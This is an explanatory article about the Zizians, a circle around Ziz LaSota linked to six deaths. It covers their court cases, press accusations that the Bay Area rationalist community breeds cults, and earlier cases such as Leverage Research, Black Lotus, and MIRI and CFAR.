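# Cult accusations against the rationalist community after the 2025 Zizian violence

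## Who are the Zizians, and what is established about the violence?

The Zizians are a loose circle of people around Ziz LaSota, a blogger who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2016 hoping to work on the dangers of artificial intelligence. Outsiders coined the name, and the people it refers to reject it and deny that they are a group or have a leader. They came to national attention in January 2025, when an attacker stabbed the landlord Curtis Lind to death in Vallejo, California, and a US Border Patrol agent, David Maland, died three days later in a shootout in northern Vermont. Five of LaSota's associates face homicide charges over these deaths and others in 2022. Because LaSota and several of the others had spent time in the Bay Area's rationalist community, the violence revived an older accusation that the community keeps producing cults.

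### The rationalist community and the word "cult"

The rationalist community is a network of people who try to improve their reasoning and who often worry about risks from AI. It grew up around LessWrong, a website Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009, and the Sequences, his long series of essays on thinking better. Two Bay Area organisations come up repeatedly in the story of the Zizians. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, studies how AI more capable than humans might cause a catastrophe and how to prevent it. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) runs workshops on reasoning. Many rationalists also belong to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose how to do the most good. Nobody keeps a membership list, and involvement ranges from only reading the website to sharing houses with other rationalists and working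 for the community's organisations.

"Cult" is a disputed word because it has no agreed definition and nearly always carries an accusation. Speakers may use it to mean strange beliefs or a domineering leader, and many scholars of religion avoid it. A narrower alternative is "high-demand group", meaning a group that takes over much of its members' time, relationships and judgement. Evidence can at least answer whether a particular group fits that description. LaSota's associates dispute the "cult" label. "My friends and I aren't a murder cult," Michelle Zajko wrote from jail, in a statement quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

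### From the boats to Vallejo

LaSota earned a degree in computer engineering at the University of Alaska Fairbanks in 2013 and left a master's programme in Illinois without finishing. She was a keen reader of LessWrong and of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, which has drawn many people into the community. In 2017, when Bay Area rents were high, she began recruiting people to live on boats, a project called the "Rationalist Fleet". The group bought a Second World War-era tugboat and sailed it from Alaska to a harbour south of San Francisco, where they struggled to maintain it and eventually abandoned it.

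Her relations with the community's institutions worsened in the same period. Anna Salamon, a co-founder of CFAR, tried to keep LaSota out of a fellowship because of her odd beliefs and her behaviour at earlier events, but a committee overruled Salamon. After more staff raised concerns, CFAR stopped inviting LaSota to its events. LaSota and her friends accused CFAR and MIRI of discriminating against trans women, misusing donations and ignoring animal welfare.

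The break became public in 2019, when LaSota, Emma Borhanian, Somni Leatham and a fourth person protested at a CFAR event at a retreat in Occidental, north of San Francisco, some of them in robes and masks. A caller to emergency services led police to believe, wrongly, that the protesters were armed. A group of children was there for a separate event, and the police response was heavy. Officers arrested all four, then came to believe that a fifth protester had a hatchet, and a SWAT team went in to evacuate the retreat. The supposed fifth protester was a maintenance worker. The protesters accused CFAR employees of making a false report and sued Sonoma County over their arrest and treatment in custody, but a court dismissed the suit. The fourth protester, who says they broke off contact with the others in 2022, pleaded no contest to misdemeanour charges in 2026. No report links this person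 to the later killings.

After the protest, a member of the rationalist community put up an anonymous website to warn others about LaSota, calling her circle a cult and naming it the "Zizians". The cult accusation thus began inside the rationalist community, more than five years before the national press took it up.

With the tugboat gone, some of the group moved into trailers and converted box trucks on a Vallejo lot owned by Lind, who had kept a boat in the same harbour. Lind said they stopped paying rent during the pandemic. He sued them for the unpaid rent, and began carrying a pistol after one of them allegedly brandished a knife.

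### What they believe

Most of what outsiders know about the group's thinking comes from blogs that LaSota and others wrote between 2018 and 2022, and it is unclear how much of it each associate accepted. The writers describe themselves as vegan anarchists and as transhumanists, who want technology to carry humans past their biological limits. They treat eating meat as a grave wrong. Barmann (2026), in *One of the Zizian Cult Members Has Now Been Charged*, connects this with their expectation that AI will take control of the Earth and their view that humans should set an example of how the powerful should treat innocent animals.

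LaSota also taught that the two hemispheres of a person's brain can have separate genders, values and interests, so one may be good and the other evil. This idea led to a practice the group called unihemispheric sleep, in which a person tries to rest one half of the brain while the other stays awake. In effect, it is a form of sleep deprivation. An associate died by suicide in 2018, and an anonymous rationalist blamed the practice. LaSota replied on her blog that the associate had not done it correctly.

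Later commentators have most often discussed the Zizian belief that one should refuse to give in to threats. LaSota based it on timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's theory that an agent should choose as if setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. She took the theory to require unbending resistance to blackmail and other perceived wrongs.

Leatham's own court filings reflect the group's outlook. According to Open Vallejo (2025), they dwell on veganism and on her rights as a transgender woman in custody, and appear to reject the legitimacy of the California justice system.

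### The six deaths

Emma Borhanian, an associate of LaSota's, was the first to die, in November 2022. Lind, then 80, later said that people living on his lot had called him over to fix a water leak and that a group then hit him on the head and stabbed him, leaving about 50 puncture wounds. The attackers ran a sword through his body and blinded him in one eye. When he regained consciousness, he shot two people, killing Borhanian, 31, and wounding Leatham. Barmann notes that the group was about to be removed from the property at the time.

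Richard and Rita Zajko, aged 72 and 69, died of gunshot wounds at their home in Chester Heights, Pennsylvania, on 31 December 2022, the day their daughter Michelle turned 30. State police found the bodies two days later. A neighbour's doorbell camera had recorded someone shouting "Mom!" and "Oh my God!". In January 2023, officers took Michelle Zajko, LaSota and another associate, Daniel Blank, from a hotel near Philadelphia airport for questioning. LaSota had faked her own death in a boating accident the previous August. Police charged her with obstruction, and all three were eventually released, LaSota on bail. She stopped coming to court in late 2023.

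There were no further killings for two years. Then, on 17 January 2025, someone killed Lind outside his property, stabbing him and cutting his throat. Lind had been due to testify about the 2022 attack. According to Barmann, the county's district attorney had named him the day before the killing as the only eyewitness to his stabbing in 2022. Prosecutors say Maximilian Snyder, a 22-year-old data scientist, killed him to keep him from testifying.

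Maland, who was 44, and Ophelia Bauckholt died at the scene of a shooting on 20 January 2025 in Coventry, Vermont. Bauckholt was a German mathematician who had worked as a trader in New York and had apparently helped pay for the group's housing. Federal agents had been watching her and her companion, Teresa Youngblut, for about a week, after a hotel employee reported that they wore black tactical clothing and that one of them carried a gun. Maland pulled their car over on Interstate 91 for an immigration check. Prosecutors allege that Youngblut drew a handgun and fired at least twice, and that Bauckholt tried to draw a weapon too. At least one agent shot at the pair. Youngblut was wounded but survived.

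The police and the press came to treat the deaths as one story because of several links between them. Snyder and Youngblut had taken out a marriage licence, and investigators believe Michelle Zajko bought guns found at the scene in Vermont. However, the charges reported so far deal with each attack separately, and none alleges a single plan behind all six deaths.

News reports usually link the group to six deaths, which VTDigger (2026) calls a string of six homicides. Associates of LaSota allegedly killed four of the six people (the Zajkos, Lind and Maland). The other two, Borhanian and Bauckholt, were associates themselves. Lind shot Borhanian in what he described as self-defence, and Bauckholt died in the exchange of fire with Border Patrol agents.

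Some accounts from 2026 give a total of eight deaths. The most likely explanation is that they include suicides among people close to the group, such as the one in 2018. The number of alleged killings stayed at six in 2026, because the new charges over the Zajkos concern two deaths that were already counted. *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026), published in November by the Baltimore news site The Banner, still gave six.

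### The court cases

As of November 2026, no convictions had been reported for any of the six deaths. The allegations below are charges, and in most of the cases prosecutors have not yet presented their evidence to a jury.

| Death | Who faces a homicide charge | Position at the latest report |
|---|---|---|
| Emma Borhanian, November 2022 | Somni Leatham and Suri Dao | Trial due to start in January 2027 |
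| Richard and Rita Zajko, December 2022 | Michelle Zajko | Charged in June 2026; she has denied killing them |
| Curtis Lind, January 2025 | Maximilian Snyder | Awaiting trial |
| David Maland, January 2025 | Teresa Youngblut | Pleaded not guilty; prosecutors seek the death penalty |
| Ophelia Bauckholt, January 2025 | No charge reported | None |

In the oldest case, Leatham and Dao are charged with trying to murder Lind and with murdering Borhanian, although Lind fired the shot. California's felony murder rule allows the murder charge on the theory that their attack caused the shooting. Courthouse News' *Judge halts case against Zizian murder suspect over competency concerns* reports that Judge John Ellis suspended the proceedings against Dao in December 2025, after a defence expert diagnosed catatonia and anorexia. The prosecutor argued that Dao was fit to stand trial. Ellis did not decide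 whether to try the two defendants separately. In October 2026 a judge added a charge of attempted escape against Leatham.

Lind's death has weakened this prosecution. Another resident of the lot, who saw the aftermath of the attack, has given sworn testimony, but Barmann describes the witness as infirm and the testimony as reportedly patchy. The Independent judged that the prosecution's position looked precarious without Lind. The same article cites court documents in which Leatham and Dao allege abuse by guards and denial of hormone medication.

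In Vermont, Youngblut's lawyers have begun to challenge the official account of the shooting. *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting* (Elder-Connors, 2026) describes a July 2026 motion in which they wrote that agents were trying to detain the pair for "alien smuggling" while knowing that Bauckholt had a valid visa. Law enforcement had earlier said that a government database appeared to show the visa as expired. A week later, *‘Substantial concerns’* (Keays, 2026) reported another defence filing, which questioned whether the officers' accounts were accurate and candid. Much of what the public knows about what happened on the motorway comes from these accounts, so the details deserve some caution until a court has tested them. *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’* (Keays, 2026) reports that Judge Christina Reiss held the first hearing in more than a year at the end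 of September 2026. She told the lawyers that she would supervise the sharing of evidence herself, and set the next hearing for 23 November.

The newest case is in Pennsylvania, where Tanner Rouse, the district attorney of Delaware County, charged Michelle Zajko on 24 June 2026 with first-degree murder, conspiracy and burglary over her parents' deaths. Rouse said that investigators could show "beyond any doubt" that she was at least partly responsible. He also conceded that "we don't have a smoking gun", according to WHYY's *Delco DA charges woman allegedly tied to extremist Zizian group with murder*. His case appears to rest on circumstantial evidence. Zajko and her parents had become estranged in early 2022, she reportedly bought several guns that year, and prosecutors allege that she later listed mistakes made during the killings, according to Law & Crime. Rouse does not claim to know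 who fired. If Zajko did not pull the trigger, he said in remarks carried by the San Mateo Daily Journal, she was "certainly aligned with those who did". He believes that she had help, but he had charged nobody else when he announced the case. Zajko had denied any crime more than a year earlier in a 20-page handwritten statement, which The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ex-Delco woman linked to extremist group denies killing her parents* (2025) covered.

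LaSota faces no reported charge over any of the deaths. Police in Maryland arrested her in February 2025, after a landowner near Frostburg recognised her from the news, and she has been in custody since. She faces state charges there that include trespassing and gun offences, and Delaware County wants her on a warrant for missing court in the obstruction case. In June 2025 a federal grand jury indicted her on the most serious reported charge, possessing firearms and ammunition while a fugitive from justice, which carries up to 15 years in prison. She pleaded not guilty that November. In March 2026 her lawyer asked for an evaluation of her competence to stand trial, citing her inability to follow the proceedings and her claim that the judge belonged to an organised crime ring. The judge agreed to the request. Fenton reported that by 12 November LaSota was to represent herself.

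## What did the press say about the rationalist community?

The earliest reports on the killings were about the suspects, and the rationalist community appeared in them mostly as the place the suspects had come from. Over the next two years, writers brought three different charges against the community itself, and often ran them together:

- that the community is itself a cult;
- that it is fertile ground for cults, because something about its habits or members makes such groups likelier to form;
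- that its ideas about AI lead people to violence.

Each of these charges could be true without the others, and each needs different evidence. Whether the community is a cult depends on how it treats its ordinary members. Whether it breeds cults depends on whether it produces more high-demand groups than similar communities do. The charge about AI depends on the motives of the people accused of the killings.

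### The first reports

On 27 January 2025 the local news site Open Vallejo connected the Vallejo and Vermont killings through Snyder and Youngblut's application for a marriage licence. It described the Zizians as "a radical offshoot of the Rationalist movement" and noted that some people called them a cult. The accusation was aimed at a splinter group, and the reporters cautioned that court records did not explicitly tie Snyder or Youngblut to the group's ideology and that the group might have no structure.

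The reporters found that both suspects had an interest in AI risk. Snyder had won $11,000 in a 2023 research contest on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. An Instagram account that appeared to be Youngblut's invited people to talk about "being vegan and ai alignment". Much of what the article reported about the group's beliefs came from Jessica Taylor, a friend of Bauckholt's who said she had warned Bauckholt about the Zizians. Taylor called the group a "murder gang". She told the reporters that some of its ideas drew on a real literature on decision theory, but that the group took it "in all these weird directions".

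The San Francisco Chronicle followed on 31 January with a long feature on how a group with Bay Area roots came to be linked to six deaths. It included another accusation against LaSota, from a CFAR employee who said LaSota sought out isolated and vulnerable trans women. In February the paper reported on a 1,500-word letter to Yudkowsky that Snyder had dictated by phone from jail. Snyder said he had once followed Yudkowsky.

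Other outlets condensed this reporting and dropped its caution. VICE's *California 'Death Cult' Linked to 6 Murders Across the US* drew on the Chronicle's feature and said that Snyder "murdered" Lind, though prosecutors had only charged him. The magazine Reason used the headline "California's Rationalist-Linked Death Cult". The Associated Press account in WHYY's *A Vermont border agent's death was the latest violence* was more restrained about the group's goals, calling them unclear, but it also reported that members called themselves "Zizians", which they deny.

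By the end of January, Max Read had written in *The Zizians and the rationalist death* that rationalism does not necessarily lead to violence but has been a "breeding ground" for groups that are cult-like at best. He predicted two to four long magazine-style features within six months, reasoning that somebody had to create a story that a streaming service could buy. Wired, the Guardian and The New York Times had each published one by early July.

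### Wired, the Guardian and Behind the Bastards

Evan Ratliff's feature for Wired, published on 21 February after years of reporting, set out the Zizians' own accusations against CFAR and MIRI. It therefore presented the community's institutions as the group's enemies as well as its origin. In a passage reproduced in Longreads' *The delirious violent impossible true story of the Zizians* (2025), Ratliff wrote that he was certain his understanding of the story was incomplete. He compared the story to a "basilisk" that could trap anyone who looked into it. He was alluding to Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment that a LessWrong user posted in 2010, in which a future AI punishes people who did not help to create it. Yudkowsky called the idea stupid and banned discussion of it on the site. Ratliff used the basilisk to describe his own unease, but several later writers used it to explain the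 violence.

On 5 March, The Guardian published a feature by J Oliver Conroy whose headline began "They wanted to save us from a dark AI future" and then mentioned the six deaths. Newser's *Alleged Cult Leader First Faked Her Own Drowning* (2025) describes the feature as an account of "hyper-intelligent young altruists" who set out to protect the world from AI. Four months later, The New York Times used a headline with almost the same structure, "She Wanted to Save the World From A.I. Then the Killings Started". Both headlines mention a fear of AI and then the killings, and readers have to infer the causal link.

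The journalist Robert Evans devoted four episodes of his podcast Behind the Bastards to the Zizians in 2025, and discussed the rationalist community at greater length than most print coverage did. He had read large parts of the original blogs and essays. He argued that rationalism is not a cult, but that some of its practices are cultish and make it easier for people to end up in one. His episode titles were less careful than his argument. The last one, "Exactly How Harry Potter Fanfic Killed A Border Patrol Agent", is a joke about Yudkowsky's fiction, but taken literally it blames the community's reading for a death.

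### The Chronicle on psychiatric crises

The Chronicle extended its coverage to the wider community on 16 May 2025, with an article headlined "Before killings linked to cultlike 'Zizians,' a string of psychiatric crises befell AI doomsdayers". According to *Possible suicide cluster linked to Zizian group on top of killings* (2025), an account of the article by the local news site SFist, it covered two people who had mental breakdowns after becoming heavily involved in the Berkeley rationalist scene, and two others who had direct links to LaSota and died by suicide.

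One of the people who had a breakdown went to prison for an assault committed during it. Speaking anonymously, this person told the paper that there is "inherent stress" in concluding that an apocalypse will kill everyone you care about.

The first of the two who died was Maia Pasek, a young trans woman from Poland. Rationalists had long discussed her 2018 death online. She had travelled to the Bay Area for a CFAR event a year earlier, then moved to the Canary Islands with her girlfriend, ostensibly to start a rationalist movement there. LaSota had been in significant contact with her and had allegedly convinced her of the theory about brain hemispheres. Salamon told the Chronicle that LaSota had boasted of the theory's effect on Pasek, though Salamon added that "boasted" was her own interpretation. Pasek's girlfriend thought there were several causes, including Pasek's general mental state.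 The second was Jay Winterford, who reportedly met LaSota at a Berkeley meetup in 2016. By 2020 Winterford was living alone in a cabin in Colorado and having sometimes hostile exchanges online with LaSota and other rationalists. She died in March 2021.

These accounts document real suffering, and Pasek's case gives some reason to think that LaSota's ideas contributed. But the accounts are much weaker evidence about rationalists in general. Reporters who look for breakdowns in a community of thousands will find some, and four cases cannot show whether breakdowns are more common there than among other young people under strain. The two suicides are also more relevant to LaSota's influence than to the community's. SFist overstated the evidence when it wrote that rationalist ideas had "pushed" at least two people into collapse, since it acknowledged in the same sentence that they might already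 have been vulnerable.

### Two features in The New York Times

Christopher Beam's profile of LaSota ran in The New York Times on 6 July 2025. He described a circle of mostly transgender or nonbinary people, several of whom had worked or interned at Google, Oracle or NASA, and quoted Salamon comparing their beliefs to those of a doomsday cult. Beam focused on how this circle had formed and left the community, but others summarised the story as an indictment of the ideas the circle had started with. California Sun published an interview with him as *Christopher Beam on how AI safety birthed a killing spree* (2025), with a blurb about tech elites who had "weaponized" fears of AI. A month later Ian Leslie retold the story in his newsletter, The Ruffian, under the heading "Rationalist Cults". He wrote that LaSota was obsessed with a rationalist theory that one should never back down from a confrontation.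 Leslie thus attributed to the community a rule that was LaSota's own reading of timeless decision theory.

What is publicly known about the attacks poorly fits the plainest form of the charge about AI, that "AI safety birthed a killing spree." Prosecutors say that Snyder wanted to silence a witness. The 2022 attack came shortly before an eviction, and the Vermont shooting began with an immigration check. The group's beliefs may still have mattered, since someone convinced that they must never yield to a threat could turn an eviction or a traffic stop into a fight. But that conviction applies to threats of any kind, and a person could hold it without expecting AI to end the world.

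The second feature, Cade Metz's "The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion" of 4 August 2025, did not mention the Zizians. Metz wrote about Lighthaven, a former hotel in Berkeley that serves as the community's de facto headquarters, and about religious-seeming practices such as group singing at the winter solstice. He quoted Greg Epstein, a Harvard chaplain, who cited the money at stake and the lives the group's vision might transform and asked "how much more cult-y does it have to be". Epstein added that cultish religions get people to neglect present problems for a fantastical future. His argument rests on the community's influence and the strangeness of its beliefs, neither of which shows that it is a high-demand group.

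Readers disagreed about whose side Metz was on. SFist found it strange that he had left out the "probably actual cult" that came from the community, and speculated, without offering evidence, that a well-connected rationalist had arranged a favourable article. Metz had described a religion, but *The Nerd Reich*, a newsletter critical of the technology industry, called it a cult in its headline, *Tech cult compound rises in Berkeley*. It illustrated the piece with a prison photograph of Sam Bankman-Fried, the effective altruist and cryptocurrency executive convicted of fraud.

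A rationalist writer, however, thought Metz had been unfair, and questioned him on the record eight days after the feature appeared. In the transcript, *My interview with Cade Metz on his reporting*, the writer objects to Metz's phrase "near-religious" and to his description of the case for AI risk as an argument based on faith. Metz replied that members of the community use stronger language themselves. He said that nobody knows how to build the systems they fear, and that lay readers need to hear about this gap in the argument. The interviewer answered that an uncertain argument is different from a leap of faith, and pointed to Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, a story Metz himself had broken. Hinton did not get his worries from the rationalist community, so its rituals cannot explain them. Metz answered that many experts disagree with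 Hinton, which is true but concerns whether the belief is correct, not whether the people who hold it belong to something like a religion.

### A trans cult or an AI cult

An outlet's politics heavily influenced which part of the story it put first. In *The Trans Cult Who Believes AI Will Either Save Us*, published in the left-wing magazine The Nation in March 2025, Byron (2025) attacked the right-wing press for making the suspects' gender the story. She recalled that some news sites had at first blamed migrants for Maland's death, and that coverage shifted once it emerged that the suspects were trans. She singled out an early New York Post article by the conservative journalist Andy Ngo for misgendering nearly everyone in it. Yet her own headline calls the group a "trans cult", which she partly withdraws in the text ("not a trans cult, not really"). She also states as fact that Snyder stabbed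 Lind to death.

Byron blamed the Zizians on Silicon Valley's libertarian politics and apocalyptic beliefs about AI, and wrote that the group may be "just the first in a new kind of tech cult". But she also wrote that many people in Silicon Valley dread a future under superintelligent AI, and that only the Zizians have allegedly killed anyone over it. This is a good reason to doubt her explanation, since something besides the belief must separate the Zizians from everyone else who holds it.

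Ngo's book, *The Zizians: Inside a Trans Death Cult*, came out on 13 October 2026. Its promotional text, reproduced in Oregon Catalyst's *Andy Ngo has new book out*, opens with "Trans violence is real". In Human Events' *ANDY NGO to POSOBIEC* (2026), he links the group to "eight very violent, brutal deaths" rather than the usual six. In November, he told Jack Posobiec of Human Events, a conservative outlet, that the established media had helped to radicalise trans people by persuading them that they face persecution, according to Nightingale (2026) in *ANDY NGO to JACK POSOBIEC*. That explanation attributes the violence to the national argument over gender and does not depend on LessWrong. Ngo has also suggested that the media neglected the case, saying in Blaze Media's *Andy Ngo exposes the Zizians* (2026), "You'd think that the media would go absolutely crazy over this." By then Wired,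 the Guardian and The New York Times had all covered it at length.

Reactions to the book split along the same lines. Taft (2026), in *Andy Ngo's 'The Zizians'*, a favourable article on the conservative site PJ Media, likened the group to the Manson Family, "but Trans, Vegan, and Weirder". On the transgender news site TransVitae, Bricki (2026), in *Anti-Trans Grifters Have an Election to Influence and Books to Sell*, called it suspicious that the book appeared three weeks before the midterm elections. Kay (2026), in *Zizians*, a review in the online magazine Quillette, returned the emphasis to AI, treating the book as an account of a "Rationalist Death Cult" that LaSota had built from AI doom and Roko's basilisk. He paired it with a history of a sect in nineteenth-century Prussia, whose founder taught that the universe arose from a fiery male being and a watery female one. If the resemblance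 is as close as Kay suggests, a group like LaSota's can form around almost any cosmology, which weakens the case for blaming AI in particular.

*Meet the AI doomsday death cult connected to a cross-country killing spree* (Cathell, 2026) appeared in the Washington Examiner, also conservative, a week before Ngo's book came out. It described the Zizians as "techno-progressives" with one shared mission, to thwart the rise of AI. Byron, by contrast, had called them "hardly leftists" and thought they wanted to make sure that AI turned out benevolent. The Associated Press had found the group's goals unclear.

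By then, writers were also using the word "cult" for things that had little to do with the killings. In September, Maréchal (2026) used it in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* to describe the technology industry's belief that it will soon build an all-powerful AI, a belief she found in SpaceX's pitch to investors. That same month, Duncan (2026) applied the word to the rationalists again in a personal essay, *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*. Duncan argued that the community's history of salvation stories and abusive experiments matters because its alumni now ask the public to trust them about AI.

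### What the people called Zizians say

In April 2026 Rolling Stone published an interview with Gwen Danielson, who had lived on the tugboat with LaSota and taken part in the 2019 protest. The interview was billed in its headline as the first account from any of the "so-called Zizians". Danielson says the break with the others came before the first attack on Lind, so the interview is better evidence about the group's early years than about the killings. Danielson had already disputed that LaSota was a cult leader, as Byron reported, and LaSota rejects the terms "Zizian" and "cult".

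Michelle Zajko had given her side a year before the Rolling Stone interview, in an open letter from jail that the Associated Press published in part. "Ziz is not my leader," she wrote, as quoted by SFist, and she called their relationship a friendship. Zajko and LaSota both face criminal charges and have an obvious interest in denying that they belong to a violent organisation. Someone inside a high-demand group may also sincerely experience it as friendship. Zajko's more specific claim is that Snyder, the man charged with killing Lind, is not part of their group. If she is right, most of the coverage has blamed LaSota's circle for a killing by someone outside it.

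## Do Leverage Research and other earlier cases show a pattern?

The charge that the rationalist community tends to produce cults is older than the Zizian killings and is based largely on other groups. The best documented of these is Leverage Research, an organisation in Oakland, California, that broke up in 2019 after some of its staff came to fear that colleagues were infecting them with demons. Writers who see a pattern usually add Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, and some add MIRI and CFAR.

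### Life at Leverage Research

The philosopher Geoff Anders founded Leverage in 2011. He told funders that the main obstacle to solving the world's worst problems was a lack of insight into human behaviour. Jaan Tallinn, a software billionaire, gave $100,000, and the investor Peter Thiel later gave several times as much. The fullest account is Laurenson's *The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0* (2026). She interviewed Anders and many former staff and had the article professionally fact-checked. She is a close friend of one of her main sources and thinks some of the group's spiritual experiences may have been real. *Over Leveraged* (2026), in the newsletter Today in Tabs, called her a friend and fan of Anders, though much of what she reports is damaging to him.

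Leverage had ties to the rationalist community. One early employee found LessWrong and then held a fellowship at MIRI, and another came through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. Leverage also hosted the first effective altruism conference, in 2013. But most of its researchers decided early on that nobody could work on AI safely, so fear of AI explains little of what followed.

Its work centred on Connection Theory, Anders's account of the mind. According to the theory, people act to reach certain basic goals, so an unwanted habit must rest on some belief about how to reach one of them, and changing that belief should remove the habit. In "charting", staff drew a person's beliefs and actions as boxes joined by arrows and looked for the belief to change. Nevin Freeman, the organisation's fifth employee, traced his unease around strangers to his beliefs about whom society considers creepy.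 He talked through these beliefs with a colleague until they seemed to shift, and felt noticeably calmer in public afterwards.

In a related technique, "belief reporting", people formed a firm intention to tell the truth and then stated what they "really" believed. In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), an essay in the magazine Asterisk, Brennan warns that someone who reported not loving their partner might end the relationship over a passing irritation.

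Staff called this kind of work on each other "debugging", and sessions could last for hours. According to *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* (2021), written anonymously by someone with friends at Leverage, everyone on the payroll had sessions with a "trainer" who was both their manager and their therapist. The same account says that perhaps half the members lived in a building that Leverage ran, and they signed agreements that stopped them from publishing almost anything. It gives the group's stated purpose as learning how people and societies work, gaining power, and eventually taking over American or world government for humanity's benefit. According to Brennan, research groups also kept their work secret from one another, so the steadier groups could not act as a check on the others.

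### Demons and the break-up

The talk of demons grew out of practices that Leverage took from the Bay Area's spiritual scene. In 2015 a funder introduced some of the staff to an energy healer, whose gestures left several of them weeping and shaking. In 2017 a second teacher brought "bodywork", a loosely defined practice of therapeutic touch. Anders had already given his colleagues a reason to trust such experiences. He had asked one of them whether he would still need a controlled trial if he took a pill and floated off the ground, then took another and floated again. Staff concluded that they could believe in very large effects without one. The argument is reasonable for levitation, but much weaker for strong feelings in a group of people who expect to have them.

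During bodywork, staff began to see mental images that seemed to match, and some decided that harmful "intention objects" could pass from one person to another. Some called these objects demons. In July 2018 Emily Crotteau, known for her skill at bodywork, called a safety meeting where colleagues reported panic attacks, paralysis and rashes. She wanted to slow the research down. She says Anders rebuked her for making others less willing to experiment, while Anders says he thought her circle wanted to monopolise the technique.

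For several months starting late that year, factions suspected one another of spreading the objects. Staff called this period the "Intention War". Colleagues told Tee Barnett that he was passing the objects on like a germ, and asked him to stop seeing a good friend. He refused and left his subgroup. Freeman proposed testing people who claimed to sense others at a distance by asking them whether anyone was standing behind a wall. No demonstration ever satisfied him. On 30 June 2019 Anders gathered the staff, took their photographs down from the wall where he had displayed everyone's role, and in effect dissolved the organisation.

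### Zoe Curzi's account and Leverage's reply

Most outsiders learned of this in 2021, when the former researcher Zoe Curzi published an essay about it. In passages that Laurenson quotes, Curzi described months of "near constant terror" of mental invasion and said she had prayed for hours most nights to get rid of demons. She also described, in a passage that Read quotes, group sessions of two to six hours in which her faction tried to identify and remove a demon sent by a rival group. She recognised many of her symptoms in a list of the after-effects of leaving a cult.

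Former colleagues supported Curzi but disputed some details. One member of her working group told Laurenson that many of the specifics were "diametrically opposed" to what had happened. Curzi also believed that at least one person had suffered a "psychic break". Laurenson contacted the person she thought Curzi most likely meant. That person denied it, and their manager said they had performed normally at work. This claim remains unproven, but Curzi is not the only person to report harm. Crotteau and her husband, James Dama, who met at Leverage, both say they have not fully recovered, and Dama still has panic attacks so severe that he cannot drive.

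Leverage offered to reimburse former staff for therapy. According to *Threads Roundup*, a summary of the dispute on LessWrong, Leverage also named intermediaries for people who did not trust it and announced that it would publicly dissociate itself from the rationalist community. Anders then ran an internal inquiry. Its findings, published in 2022, attributed many of the bad experiences to the challenges of a "complex, emotionally intense, and unusual project", but they can hardly settle the question because Anders, Leverage's founder, was investigating his own conduct. Crotteau and Dama, who took part in the inquiry, now say it "whitewashed" what happened.

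Experiences inside Leverage varied. The 2021 list's anonymous author knew some former members who felt severely harmed and others who considered the project deeply worthwhile. Staff who built a cryptocurrency company had much more ordinary working lives than the psychology staff. "High-demand group" fairly describes Leverage for the psychology staff, because it supplied their work, housing, friends and therapy, and its critics and sympathisers agree on most of those facts.

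### Black Lotus, MIRI and CFAR

Black Lotus had a single dominant figure, Brent Dill, who built a system of ideas from the role-playing game Mage: The Ascension. Brennan's interviewees said he taught his followers to see a selfish motive behind every choice. If a follower objected to something Dill had done, he would ask several others for their opinion and send the one who agreed with him to talk to the objector. One member also credited Dill with rescuing him from a dead-end job by putting him in charge of building the camp, through which the member learned he could lead a team.

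In 2018 two people accused Dill of abusing them during relationships that began when he was about twice their age. CFAR, where he had volunteered, had looked into earlier complaints, and its committee had largely cleared him. According to a Bloomberg report that Read quotes, CFAR later called its response "terribly inadequate", disbanded the committee and banned him from its events. Dill did not answer Bloomberg's requests for comment. In *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research*, a LessWrong discussion, a former CFAR manager said CFAR's leaders maintained that they had not known of the abuse and acted once they learned of it.

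Jessica Taylor, the friend of Bauckholt's who later spoke to Open Vallejo, accused the community's central organisations more directly. She was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, and in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021) she argued that most of what people condemned at Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR. MIRI had told researchers not to ask each other about their projects. Colleagues had tried to convince her that she endangered the world by talking openly about AI. In October 2017, after taking psychedelic drugs, she had a psychotic break in which she believed she had destroyed parts of the world with demonic powers. She knew of at least three other people in the same social circle who had been in psychiatric hospitals.

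Nate Soares, a senior figure at MIRI, replied that Taylor was truthfully reporting her memories but had misunderstood some conversations. For example, when he had described a plan for preventing an AI catastrophe, she had taken "we" to mean MIRI, but he meant humanity. Salamon first wrote that Taylor's post spoke for her. After colleagues objected, she agreed that Leverage's psychology teams had been considerably worse. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and well-known rationalist blogger, blamed the breakdowns on a circle around a former head of MIRI. People who knew the man disputed this, and one commenter on *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* observed that Alexander was crediting him with about as much power over other people's minds as Leverage's staff had feared from each other.

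Taylor's post is strong evidence about her own illness and the secrecy at MIRI. As she acknowledged, it is weaker evidence that MIRI or CFAR caused the other breakdowns, because several of the people were not employees and most people around the two organisations had no such crisis. She also objected to calling even Leverage a cult, because she thought ordinary companies often do similar damage to their employees.

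### Why these groups formed

Brennan's essay is the most detailed attempt to explain the pattern. Brennan, a rationalist, interviewed ten people associated with such groups, including former partners and the father of a child's best friend. These personal ties made the interviews unusually candid, although ten people chosen this way are not a representative sample. Their accounts can help explain how these groups worked, but they cannot show how common such groups are.

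The first part of the explanation is who joins. In Brennan's reading, the Sequences imply that readers can learn an art of thinking that will solve their problems and put them among the few people who shape humanity's future. Newcomers then find a community of ordinary people. The promise appeals most to those with serious problems, and many members of the troubled groups were mentally ill, unemployed or barely able to pay for housing. Transgender people cut off by their families could find acceptance there. Members with few alternatives also found it harder to leave.

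Vulnerability cannot be the whole explanation, however. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined Benton House, the first rationalist group house, and he believed that the future depended on his learning to program. He recovered and became a programmer. Brennan attributes his better outcome to how his housemates handled his idealism.

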